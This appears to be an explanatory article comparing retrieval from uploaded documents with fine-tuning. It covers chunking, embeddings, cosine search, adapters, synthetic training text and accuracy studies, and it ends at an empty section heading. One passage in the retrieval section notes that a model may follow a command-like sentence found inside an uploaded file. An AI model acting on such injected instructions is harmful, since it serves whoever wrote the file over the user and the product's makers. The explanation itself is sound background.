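# Answering from uploaded documents instead of fine-tuning: accuracy, updating, provenance and injected instructions

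## What does a model do when it answers from an uploaded file?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time from the text before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Many people now use them to ask about their own documents, like a contract or a staff handbook, which were not in the model's training data. To get good answers, they can include the document's text in the model's input when they ask a question. The alternative is to train the model further on the document, so that the content is stored in the model itself.

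The small pieces are tokens, and a token is usually a word or part of one. Training sets the model's weights, often billions of numbers that together turn the tokens so far into a probability for every possible next token. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) describes the training process that the main model families share, which is pretraining on a very large body of text followed by fine-tuning on a smaller, more specific set. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but answering questions leaves them exactly as they were, even after a thousand questions about a contract.

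The context window is the text that a model can read at once when it answers, and its content changes from one question to the next. It holds the product maker's instructions, the conversation so far, the user's question and any text from a file. Its size is limited. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* estimates that a window of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 200 pages, and some models have had windows of a million tokens since 2024.

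The difference between the two approaches is easy to write down. Let x be the question, d the document, y the answer and θ the weights. A model that answers from a file in its context computes

p(y | x, d; θ)

while a model that someone has fine-tuned on the file computes

p(y | x; θ′)

In the first expression the document is an input, like the question, and whoever runs the system can remove or replace it before the next question. The second expression no longer contains the document, and whatever remains of it is in the difference between θ and θ′, spread over many numbers that nobody can read as sentences. Researchers call knowledge in the weights parametric and knowledge in an outside store non-parametric.

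### Three routes from file to answer

Suppose a company's uploaded travel policy sets a general hotel limit of $180 a night but, several pages later, allows $300 in London. If an employee asks how much a London hotel may cost, the right answer is $300.

In the simplest method, software extracts the file's text and places all of it in the context window with the question. The model then has both passages and can compare the exception with the rule. This works as long as the file fits in the window, but the model has to process the entire policy even to answer a question about one line.

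Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, avoids the size limit. Software cuts the file into short passages, called chunks, searches for those most relevant to the question, and places only those in the window. Guruprakash and Krithika call this the default pattern for companies whose models must answer from documents the vendor did not train them on.

The remaining option is to fine-tune a model on the policy, or on questions and answers based on it. The model then receives the employee's question without the policy and has to produce the $300 figure from its weights, which is harder to achieve than it sounds.

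When a user uploads a file, a chat assistant loads it, searches it, or does both, according to the makers' documentation. The model is not fine-tuned on the file before it answers. A company may still train later models on uploaded files, but that is a separate process and does not affect the current answer. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, whether OpenAI does this depends on the service and the user's settings, and it does not train on content from business customers.

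### Retrieval step by step

The system first has to convert a PDF or slide deck to plain text, which can lose information. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, extracts text from Word files and presentations, runs Python code on spreadsheets, and ignores images embedded in any file other than a PDF. If the company's London limit appeared only in a picture of a table in a Word file, no later step could recover it.

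Next the software cuts the text into chunks. OpenAI's developer guide, *Retrieval*, gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens, with an overlap of 400 between one chunk and the next. The overlap is meant to keep a sentence on a boundary whole in at least one chunk, but it nearly doubles the amount of text to store. For example, a policy of 10,000 tokens becomes 24 chunks, or about 19,000 tokens. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes chunk size as a balance between completeness of information and precision of retrieval. A long chunk keeps a rule together with its exceptions, while a short one is easier to match to a narrow question.

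A second, usually much smaller model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. An earlier OpenAI service, which the company scheduled to close in August 2026, used 256 numbers per chunk, according to the *Assistants File Search* documentation. Embedding models are trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, whether or not the texts share words. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a question about when people went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores 65% for similarity of meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares 40% of its words and scores 28%.

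The system stores the chunks, their embeddings and some metadata, such as the file name or date, in a searchable index that every later step depends on. All of this happens once, at upload, and the original file can then be deleted. For example, Google's File Search tool for developers building on its Gemini models deletes the raw file after 48 hours but keeps the indexed data until the customer deletes it.

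When the employee asks the question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector q. The system compares q with the vector d of each chunk, most often by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so that only direction counts. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The system then keeps the k best chunks. If D is the set of all chunks in the index, the selection is

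Tₖ(q) = the subset S of D with |S| = k that maximises Σ cos(q, d), summed over d in S

which comes to sorting the chunks by score and cutting the list after the k-th.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the travel policy has three chunks, every vector has length 1, and the question about London hotels has the vector (0.8, 0.6). If the London chunk has the vector (0.6, 0.8), its score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

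| Chunk | Vector | Score | In the top 2? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London hotel limit, $300 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | yes |
| General hotel limit, $180 | (1, 0) | 0.80 | yes |
| Train tickets | (0, 1) | 0.60 | no |

With k = 2, the model receives both hotel passages but not the one on trains. If the London passage had ranked third, the model would have had only the general limit to work from, and $180 would have looked correct.

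Working systems add to this process. Comparing a question with millions of vectors one by one is slow, so they use approximate search, which looks at only part of the index. They also combine the embedding search with an older method that scores shared words, because embeddings can miss an exact product code or surname. Some systems rewrite the question first. In OpenAI's example, a polite sentence asking for the height of the main office building becomes "primary office building height". A slower, more accurate model may then re-rank the candidates. The number of passages retrieved, k, also varies. OpenAI's search returns up to 10 results by default and up to 50 if the developer asks for more. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose five to balance retrieval quality against the space available in the context.

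Finally, the software assembles the prompt. Singh and colleagues simply joined the retrieved passages end to end and put the question after them. The model then writes its answer by predicting tokens, as it always does. The search scores only determined which passages entered the context window, so the model has to work out from the wording whether the London limit overrides the general one.

The model receives the policy, the question and the product maker's instructions as a single sequence of tokens. They differ in position and in the markers around them, but they are all the same kind of text, so the model can end up following a sentence worded as a command in a file.

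### Where the method comes from

Three papers within about six months set out the main ideas. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a system by the name of kNN-LM that goes through a collection of text and stores, for every position in it, a vector for the words so far together with the word that came next. While the model writes, the system looks up the stored positions nearest to the current one and mixes the words that followed them into the model's own prediction:

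p(w) = λ · p(w from the store) + (1 − λ) · p(w from the model)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers tune. They measured the result by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on a collection of books. Giving it a store made from other books brought this down to 20.47, with no further training, against 11.89 for a model trained on books in the first place. So the store closed a little over 60% of the gap. It did so at a high price in storage, since it needs a vector for every token. On Wikipedia text, *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) puts such a store at 570 GiB, compared with about 5 GiB for the plain passages and a keyword index of the kind RAG can use.

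Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, retrieved documents instead of single words, and trained the search component together with the language model. Their complaint about ordinary models was that nobody can tell which facts the weights hold or where, and that storing more facts takes an ever larger network. In REALM the model fills in a missing word y in a sentence x with the help of a retrieved document z. A training step raises the relevance score of z exactly when

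p(y | z, x) > p(y | x)

that is, when the right word is more probable with this document than it is on average over the documents the retriever might have picked. No human has to label which documents are relevant, because a document earns its rank by helping the prediction.

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each and joined the index to BART, a text-writing model with 400 million weights. One of their two versions computed the answer as

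p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top k chunks z

This differs from what most people now mean by RAG. The model read each chunk separately with the question, and the system averaged the results, giving more weight to chunks with higher scores. That would have worked poorly on the travel policy. The paper's exponential formula converts the scores 0.96 and 0.80 into weights of 0.54 for the London passage and 0.46 for the general one. If the model gives nearly all the probability to $300 after reading the first and to $180 after reading the second, the average only just favours $300. A trained retriever can give the two passages much more widely separated scores than these toy vectors do. A model that has both passages in one window can recognise that the London rule is an exception to the general one.

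Lewis and colleagues also argued that, whatever the accuracy, a store of plain text has an advantage over weights because people can read and rewrite it. To test this, they listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same model who held each one, once with a Wikipedia index from each date. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the wrong index, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. The test was small, its questions all had the same simple form, and the model missed about three in ten even with the right index. Still, the drop is hard to explain unless the answers came mostly from the index.

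A model answers mostly from the uploaded file, but what it learned in training always contributes too. On one set of questions, when no retrieved chunk contained the right answer, one retrieval system still gave it 11.8% of the time.

### How current products choose

ChatGPT Enterprise combines loading and searching. According to OpenAI's help page, which still describes models with a 128,000-token window, uploaded text can fill up to 110,000 tokens of that window. The system loads files whole if they fit. If a single file is longer, it loads the first 110,000 tokens and can reach the rest only by search. With several files, it first divides 55,000 tokens equally, then divides another 55,000 in proportion to what is left of each. Two files of 50,000 and 115,000 tokens would get 38,750 and 71,250. Users can't easily see where the cut fell, and a London limit on a late page may not be loaded.

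Claude's projects, which are workspaces with a shared set of files, load every file into the context window until the material approaches the window's limit. For paying users, the system then switches to retrieval automatically, which raises capacity by up to ten times, according to Anthropic's *What are projects?*. Anthropic explains elsewhere that the model then has a tool for searching the project's files instead of receiving them all at once.

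NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with a chosen set of sources, has to search them because a notebook can hold many times more text than a million-token window. Google's *Frequently asked questions* lists a limit of 50 sources per notebook, each up to 500,000 words, for a total of 25 million words. When a notebook has many sources, the system first retrieves the most relevant information and then builds the answer from it, according to The New School's *NotebookLM FAQs & Troubleshooting*, a university help page. The user can narrow the search by selecting only some of the sources. The answers include quotations from the sources, and users can click a quotation to see it in the original, according to Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*.

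Developers who build their own products can rent the whole pipeline. OpenAI's *File search* describes a tool in which the model determines when to search and the reply cites the files. The developer receives the retrieved passages only on request.

A model that does its own searching can also search more than once. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the older GPT-series models ran one search per question. OpenAI's reasoning models of the same period, the o-series, typically ran two or three in sequence and could reword later searches based on earlier results. One search is enough for the London hotel question, but an employee who asks for the limits in London, Paris and Tokyo, and whether breakfast counts towards them, needs several. OpenAI warned that even the o-series could struggle with questions that needed more than three searches.

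Repeated searching helps less with questions about a whole document. A search finds the passages most like the question, but a request to summarise a 600-page report doesn't resemble any particular passage. OpenAI lists summaries of very large documents and comparisons of several large files among the tasks that its mixed method can handle poorly. It advises users to split the document, summarise each part, and then ask for a summary of those summaries.

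## How can facts from documents be trained into a model, and why is it hard?

Training a model on the travel policy means changing its weights until it can give the $300 London limit without seeing the policy. The most direct method is continued pretraining. The model goes on predicting the next token, as it did in its original training, but now on the new documents. For a text made of the tokens u₁, u₂ and so on, training lowers the loss

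L(θ) = − Σ log p(uₜ | u₁ … uₜ₋₁; θ), summed over all positions t

The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. If "$300" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 1% after the words "In London the limit is", that position adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. Once the probability reaches 90%, the position adds only about 0.1.

To get there, the training software computes the gradient ∇L, which says how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

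θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the step size and is often around 0.00001. The software repeats this for thousands of batches of text. Fine-tuning on questions and answers works the same way, except that usually only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. Either way, each update changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the model also uses those weights to predict everything else.

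Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so a company with ten sets of documents would end up with ten complete models. An adapter is much smaller. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product corrects it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has 16,777,216 weights. With r = 8, A and B together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, which is 256 times fewer. But the correction can change the matrix's output in only eight independent directions. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

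### Memorising a text without learning its facts

A model can predict a document almost perfectly and still fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked them about the other half.

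When each person had one biography, the model reproduced the facts in it with over 99% accuracy, measured on the first token of each fact, but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Training a model more than five times larger for 1,350 passes over the data did not solve the problem. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and the sentences in a different order, accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%. Changing only the wording gave 41%, and shuffling the same six sentences five ways gave 70%.

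To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal activations as it processed a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding facts, as if it had learned that someone with this birthday, university and subject works at this company. That link didn't help with the question, which gives only the name. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could read nearly all six facts as soon as it had processed the name.

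In the same way, a model trained on one copy of the travel policy might produce "$300" only when given the sentences before it. An employee who asks about London hotels doesn't type those sentences first.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that the timing of the questions matters. When they mixed questions about half of the people into the original training instead of saving them for later, the model answered questions about the other half with 86.6% accuracy, even with only one biography per person. The models were tiny and the text was artificial, but later experiments with larger models and real documents showed much the same trouble with plain text.

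In another experiment from the same month, varied wording did not help a model recall facts in reverse order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", with 30 paraphrases of each. For facts that put the description first, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time when the question also gave the description. For facts that put the name first, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time when the question gave the name. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was about zero in both cases, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The paraphrases always kept the original order of name and description, which may be why they did not help.

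The researchers saw a similar pattern in facts that GPT-4 had learned from ordinary text. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact that was in its context window, however. A model reading an uploaded policy can therefore answer "Which city has a $300 limit?" as easily as "What is the limit in London?", while a model trained on the policy may have learned to answer only one of those questions.

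Later work explained the reversal curse and found ways to reduce it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on facts in one direction leaves the part of the weight matrix needed for the other direction at zero. The model is then no more likely to produce the right name than any other, as Berglund and colleagues had observed. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions.

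But such training may not make the model store each fact as one entry that it can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods on four sets of reversal questions. Every method that succeeded made the model predict the missing name during training, and the model appeared to store the two directions as separate entries. If so, the practical remedy is to state each fact in both directions in the training text.

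Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make its answers about other things worse. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of unfamiliar facts in a set of fine-tuning questions. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than those that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate, meaning to give false answers as if they were true, rose linearly. The researchers concluded that models get most of their facts from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts.

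*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews follow-up studies, which suggest two causes. When a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it tends to imitate the answers it saw in training for facts it didn't know. New answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts, so "$300" could turn up in a reply about train fares. The 2024 result is still a warning about short question-and-answer sets, but its broader conclusion, that fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts, looks weaker now that researchers train on far more varied text.

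### Writing more text from the same documents

If a model must be trained on many versions of a fact and the document states it only once, another model can write the other versions. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, did this with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, first prompts a language model to list the people, places and ideas in a document. It then prompts the model to write about how the items in each pair and each group of three are related in that document. A list of 20 items has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a short document can yield over a thousand different texts.

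GPT-4 Turbo wrote 455 million tokens this way, about 350 times the length of the originals. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on this text and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions without the documents. Its accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22% (guessing would give 25%). Training on the original documents alone lowered its accuracy. Training on simple rephrasings helped, but accuracy grew much more slowly with the amount of text than it did with this method.

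EntiGraph adds no new facts, so the improvement needs explaining. Yang and colleagues suggest that it rearranges facts that the documents leave apart. For example, one page of the travel policy might say that London is an exception to the general limit, and another that exceptions need a manager's approval. A generated text about London and approval would state the connection directly. In their mathematical model, accuracy after t generated texts is roughly

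Acc(t) ≈ p + C · (1 − Σ μₖ (1 − aₖ)ᵗ), summed over groups k of related pairs

Here p is the share of relations that the documents state directly, and C reflects the share that a reader could deduce from them. Each group k makes up a fraction μₖ of the deducible pairs, and each new text fills in a pair from that group with probability aₖ. The new texts tend to fill in the easy pairs first, so accuracy rises quickly, then more slowly, and levels off at p + C. The formula fitted the measurements closely. It also implies that rewriting the documents, however many times, can't teach a model anything that doesn't follow from them.

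The method also seemed to limit hallucination. The researchers asked their models to summarise articles from memory and used GPT-4 to check each claim. When asked for longer summaries, the model trained on the original text mostly added false claims, while the EntiGraph model added important true claims and only a few false ones. Gekhman and colleagues tested for damage to older knowledge, which this test did not measure, so the result only partly addresses their concern.

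A year later, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, let the model choose how to study. It reads a document and proposes ways to learn it, such as putting events on a timeline, explaining an idea by analogy or testing itself. It then applies each one separately to write new training text. The main test used the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 obscure factual questions, about 0.1% of Wikipedia. A second used company financial reports. For each method, the researchers generated about 4 billion words and trained Llama 3.1 8B. The scores are percentages of correct answers without the documents:

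| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Financial reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general strategies | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, strategies suited to the test | 66.3 | 25.2 |

Variety again seems to matter more than how many of the answers the training text states. Lin and colleagues checked 100 of the Wikipedia questions and found that the generated question-and-answer pairs covered the most answers, but the model trained on them scored lower than the one trained on Active Reading's more varied texts. The Wikipedia result slightly overstates how well Active Reading teaches *new* facts, because the model had already seen those articles in pretraining, whereas it would not have seen a company's private policy.

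The exact recipe may matter less than the amount and variety of text. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated training text with only seven fixed prompts, which asked for things like key concepts, case studies and a teacher's explanation. With the same 265 documents and 455 million tokens as EntiGraph, they reached 57.03%, against 56.22% for EntiGraph and 51.75% for Active Reading. On 200 short Wikipedia passages, their model reached 91.27%, almost the same as the original model scored when given the passages. But the questions were easy, with answers that were phrases from the passages, and the generated text was 4,000 times as long as the originals. The first 22 million tokens brought accuracy to 87.68%, and the remaining 98 million added less than four percentage points.

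Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, found that training on rewritten documents or generated questions alone stopped helping much after a while, but an equal mixture of the two kept improving results up to 700 million tokens. They suspected that the documents mainly supply facts while the questions teach the model how to recall them. To test this, they mixed rewritten stories with questions about unrelated medical records. The model answered questions about the stories better than it did after training on rewritten stories alone, although mixing in questions about the stories worked best. Labelling each generated text with its source, such as the story's title or the company's name, also helped.

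Han and colleagues also estimated how much text a model needs before it does as well without the documents as the original model does with retrieval. The smallest model they tried, with 1.7 billion weights, needed 813 times the length of the originals, and the largest, with 14 billion, needed 102 times. For an 8-billion-weight model the figure was 142, which for a travel policy of 10,000 tokens would mean 1.4 million tokens of rewrites. They approximate the computation by

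C ≈ 2MD + 6ND

where M is the number of weights in the model that writes the text, N the number in the model that learns from it, and D the number of generated tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training it takes about six. Their largest run used a 70-billion-weight writer, an 8-billion-weight learner and 700 million tokens. It came to 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, three quarters of them for writing. That is 18.5 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, if it ran at its top speed throughout, which no real system does. A company could afford this for a stable handbook, but probably not every time someone changes a hotel limit.

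The amount of text required may fall. *DKL* (2026) describes a method that trains on the documents together with generated questions. Increasing the number of questions eightfold, from half the standard amount to four times the standard amount, improved its results by only 2.24%, while a competing method gained over 10% from the same increase. Smaller projects can also save money by having the model paraphrase the documents itself instead of using a stronger model. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, taught an older 7-billion-weight model the contents of 117 recent news articles. Training on the articles alone helped only modestly, but accuracy rose steadily with more rewrites, and the model's own paraphrases worked about as well as those by GPT-4o.

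All of these methods depend on accurate rewrites. If the writing model gets the London limit wrong in some of its texts, the error becomes part of the training data. The prompts therefore instruct the model to stick to the source, but hundreds of millions of tokens are too many to check by hand.

### What the model forgets

Training a model on new facts can damage its old abilities because both depend on the same weights. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Abonizio and colleagues tracked it with seven standard tests of reasoning and general knowledge. A small amount of training on the news articles raised the average score, perhaps because of how the tests are scored. The score generally fell as they added more rewrites of the articles, and so more training.

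The usual protection is replay, mixing ordinary pretraining text in with the new material. Yang, Han, Lin and their colleagues all did this, and Han's group used a 10% share. Lin's group found that training on more articles requires far more replay. When they added other Wikipedia articles to the training set, accuracy on the original questions dropped sharply. Raising the learning rate helped the model learn new facts but damaged its older skills. As they increased the ordinary text and the other rewritten articles together, the model recovered both its older skills and the original facts, with no additional training steps on those facts.

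Partly recovered models made odd mistakes. When asked who won a certain computing award in 2010, one named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. The article mentions both winners, so the model had in some sense retained the right document but mixed up the details. The equivalent error with the travel policy would be to give the Paris limit for London.

Lin and colleagues then applied Active Reading to all of Wikipedia's roughly six million articles. They generated 1 trillion tokens, mixed them with another trillion of ordinary text and trained on the mixture four times over. The resulting model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5% on a test of obscure facts, up from 7.3%. That beat Llama's 405-billion-weight model but was far below the 66% achieved with the small, targeted set of articles. Although half its training was on ordinary text, WikiExpert got worse at school mathematics problems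 (from 54.4% to 48.6%) and at writing short programs (from 48.0% to 39.4%). Most other scores barely moved. Replay therefore protects many abilities, but anyone who trains a model on documents should also test unrelated skills.

Adapters do not solve this by themselves. The original weights stay fixed, but the model still calculates with W + BA whenever the adapter is on. In *Generation-Augmented Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a rank-8 adapter trained on specialist science questions reduced accuracy on general questions from 42.16% to 37.72%. Switching the adapter off reverses this loss, so a system that can identify which questions need the adapter can avoid much of the problem.

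### Between the context and the weights

Some newer methods keep the main model unchanged but give it something more compact than the document's text. One of them reduces what the model has to store when it reads a file. Normally, each layer computes and stores two sets of numbers for every token, the key and the value, which the model uses to process later tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B this store, the KV cache, takes about 128 kilobytes per token at the usual precision, or roughly 13 gigabytes for a file of 100,000 tokens.

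Cartridges, a method Eyuboglu and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the cache a model builds while reading documents with a much smaller one trained for those documents. The model generates conversations about the documents, and training adjusts the numbers in the small cache until the model answers much as it would with the full text. The system can then reuse the small cache for every question, which saves memory and reading time when many people ask about the same documents, but each new collection needs its own training run. The entries in the small cache don't correspond to particular tokens, so the model has no passage to copy from and the system can't point to the line behind an answer. Exact wording and rarely mentioned numbers are likely to be the least reliable.

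Doc-to-LoRA, from 2026, avoids a separate training run for each new document, but it requires first training a second network on many documents. That network then reads a new document and directly outputs the matrices A and B of an adapter for it, without the hundreds of rewrites or thousands of gradient steps. With the adapter, the main model can answer questions without having the document in its context. A changed travel policy would only need another pass through the second network. The result is still an adapter, though, so nobody can look inside it for the sentence about London.

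Li and colleagues propose Generation-Augmented Generation, a method that passes knowledge from a small specialist model to a larger general one. They train the specialist, which has 1.7 billion weights, first on scientific papers and then on questions and answers in the same field. When a user asks a question, the specialist writes background text. The system compresses the specialist's internal activations into four vectors, and a trained converter translates these into the form the larger model uses for its input tokens. The larger model, which has 8 billion weights, receives the question and the four vectors, but not the background text, and writes the answer.

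Four vectors take up far less of the context window than retrieved text, which averaged 666 tokens per question in the comparison. Computation fell by about half, from 18.7 to 8.7 trillion operations per question, but waiting time fell by only a tenth, to 10.6 seconds, because the specialist has to write its background text first. Accuracy on general questions stayed the same as the original model's. A single vector made the specialist answers noticeably worse, while eight were no better than four. The specialist is still a fine-tuned model, so it has to be retrained when the documents change.

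In one example from their work, a question concerned the vaccine ingredient AbISCO-300. The search step of an ordinary retrieval system returned passages about AbISCO-100, and the model in effect declined to answer. Generation-Augmented Generation did answer, but its four vectors contain no text that a user could read or quote. A user of the retrieval system could at least open the passages and see what had gone wrong. The specialist's background text can be printed, but a model wrote it and it may be wrong, so the user would have to search the original papers to check an answer.

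## Which gives more accurate answers, retrieval or fine-tuning?

In most direct comparisons, a model that retrieves passages answers more questions correctly than one fine-tuned on the documents. Its lead has ranged from almost nothing to 37 percentage points, but in one recent study the fine-tuned model was clearly more accurate. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers trained the model and what they asked it.

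### Early results

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, tested three open models with about 7 billion weights each. To get facts the models could not have seen, they collected Wikipedia passages about events in the United States between August and November 2023. GPT-4 then wrote 910 multiple-choice questions from those passages. Fine-tuning here meant continued pretraining, either on the passages alone or on the passages plus ten paraphrases of each. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 25%:

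| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Retrieval | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Fine-tuning with paraphrases | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| Fine-tuning with paraphrases, plus retrieval | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

Accuracy rose with every added paraphrase, which fits the later work on synthetic text, but even with ten, fine-tuning was still far less accurate than retrieval. Fine-tuning also made the models worse at using retrieved passages. Llama 2 trained on the plain passages scored 32.6% with retrieval, less than the original model scored without any documents.

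The test suited retrieval because each question came from a single passage in the store. On five academic subjects that the models had partly learned in pretraining, such as anatomy and prehistory, retrieval still beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons, but almost always by less than ten points. Some of those small leads may come partly from choosing the number of retrieved passages that scored best. In one version of the astronomy test, Mistral's score varied between 65.8% and 72.4% depending on that number, and the published comparison uses the highest score. The researchers found no pattern that would help choose the number in advance, except in anatomy, where two passages consistently worked well.

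*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested fine-tuning but not retrieval, and showed how much a fine-tuned model's score can depend on the wording of the questions. The researchers used OpenAI's and Google's commercial fine-tuning services to train five models on questions and answers, for up to 30 passes over the data. GPT-4o learned to answer every training question about recent news, but got only 56% right when the questions were reworded. On questions about invented people, rewording reduced its accuracy from 91% to 19%. The smaller GPT-4o mini did much better on the reworded questions, scoring 98% on news and 89% on invented people. Google's two Gemini 1.5 models correctly answered at most 6% of even the training questions on these two topics.

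One model learned that the temperature at the start of a baseball game on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees. It answered 93 when the question was reworded, and 103 when the question was about the same date in 2030. The researchers also taught models new names for functions in a programming library. OpenAI's models gave the new name at least 94% of the time when asked directly, but got only 6% to 18% of coding tasks right when they had to use it. Testing the fine-tuned models with only the training questions would not have revealed these errors.

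Fine-tuning did better in a 2024 case study on agriculture by Balaguer and colleagues, who trained on generated questions and answers. Abonizio and colleagues reported that accuracy increased significantly after fine-tuning, which also worked well with retrieval. Ovadia's group had found that the two did not work well together, but had trained only on plain text and paraphrases.

### Drawing conclusions from new facts

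A retrieval system gives the model a few relevant passages, while fine-tuning has to teach it the whole collection. When retrieval gives more accurate answers, it is therefore hard to tell whether the search helped or whether models reason better about text in their context window. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches without a search step in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts or placed all or a large part of the set in its context window, then asked questions that required some inference.

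The model answered reversed questions about the made-up celebrities from the reversal-curse experiments almost perfectly from context, but almost never correctly after fine-tuning. The researchers then built a richer dataset of 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with everything renamed using nonsense words. For example, if one article stated that gruds are abmes and another that abmes are rony, the model had to conclude that gruds are rony. Context still gave better results, but by a smaller margin. This time the fine-tuned model answered some reversed questions correctly, perhaps because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. Neither method helped much with categories that had only one fact in the articles.

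The researchers closed the gap by changing the training text. They placed the documents in a model's context, asked it to write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then matched the model that had the documents in context, and in many cases beat it. As with EntiGraph, the added text states connections that the original documents leave implicit.

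The advantage of context also depends on the model. With a smaller version of Gemini Flash, context did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some kinds of question, including the syllogisms. The researchers put only an eighth of the largest set of articles in the context window, because the model became less accurate as the context grew.

### When training catches up

If varied training text can close the gap in inference, enough of it might also close the gap in plain recall. Abonizio and colleagues compared retrieval with the rewriting methods on their 117 news articles and 468 questions. Using keyword search to give the model the single best-matching article worked almost as well as always giving it the correct one. Accuracy dropped sharply when the system instead retrieved the five best chunks of 512 tokens, although the model, articles and search method were the same.

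A model fine-tuned on up to 40 rounds of rewrites in three styles, plus generated questions and answers, was as accurate as whole-article retrieval and therefore more accurate than chunk retrieval. Without the generated questions, it only approached the accuracy of chunk retrieval. The higher result may be slightly inflated, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and test questions, and some of them may be similar.

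Fine-tuning can match retrieval's accuracy on a small, fixed collection, and whether it does better depends partly on the quality of the search it is compared with. These articles were also easy to search because each fit into Llama 2's small context window and each question concerned only one article. A single search that retrieves one article isn't enough for a question that draws on two.

Placing irrelevant retrieved news before questions from seven general tests lowered accuracy more than all but one of the training methods did. Retrieval left the model's weights unchanged, so a system that skips the search for such questions would avoid this loss.

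### Two recent studies that disagree

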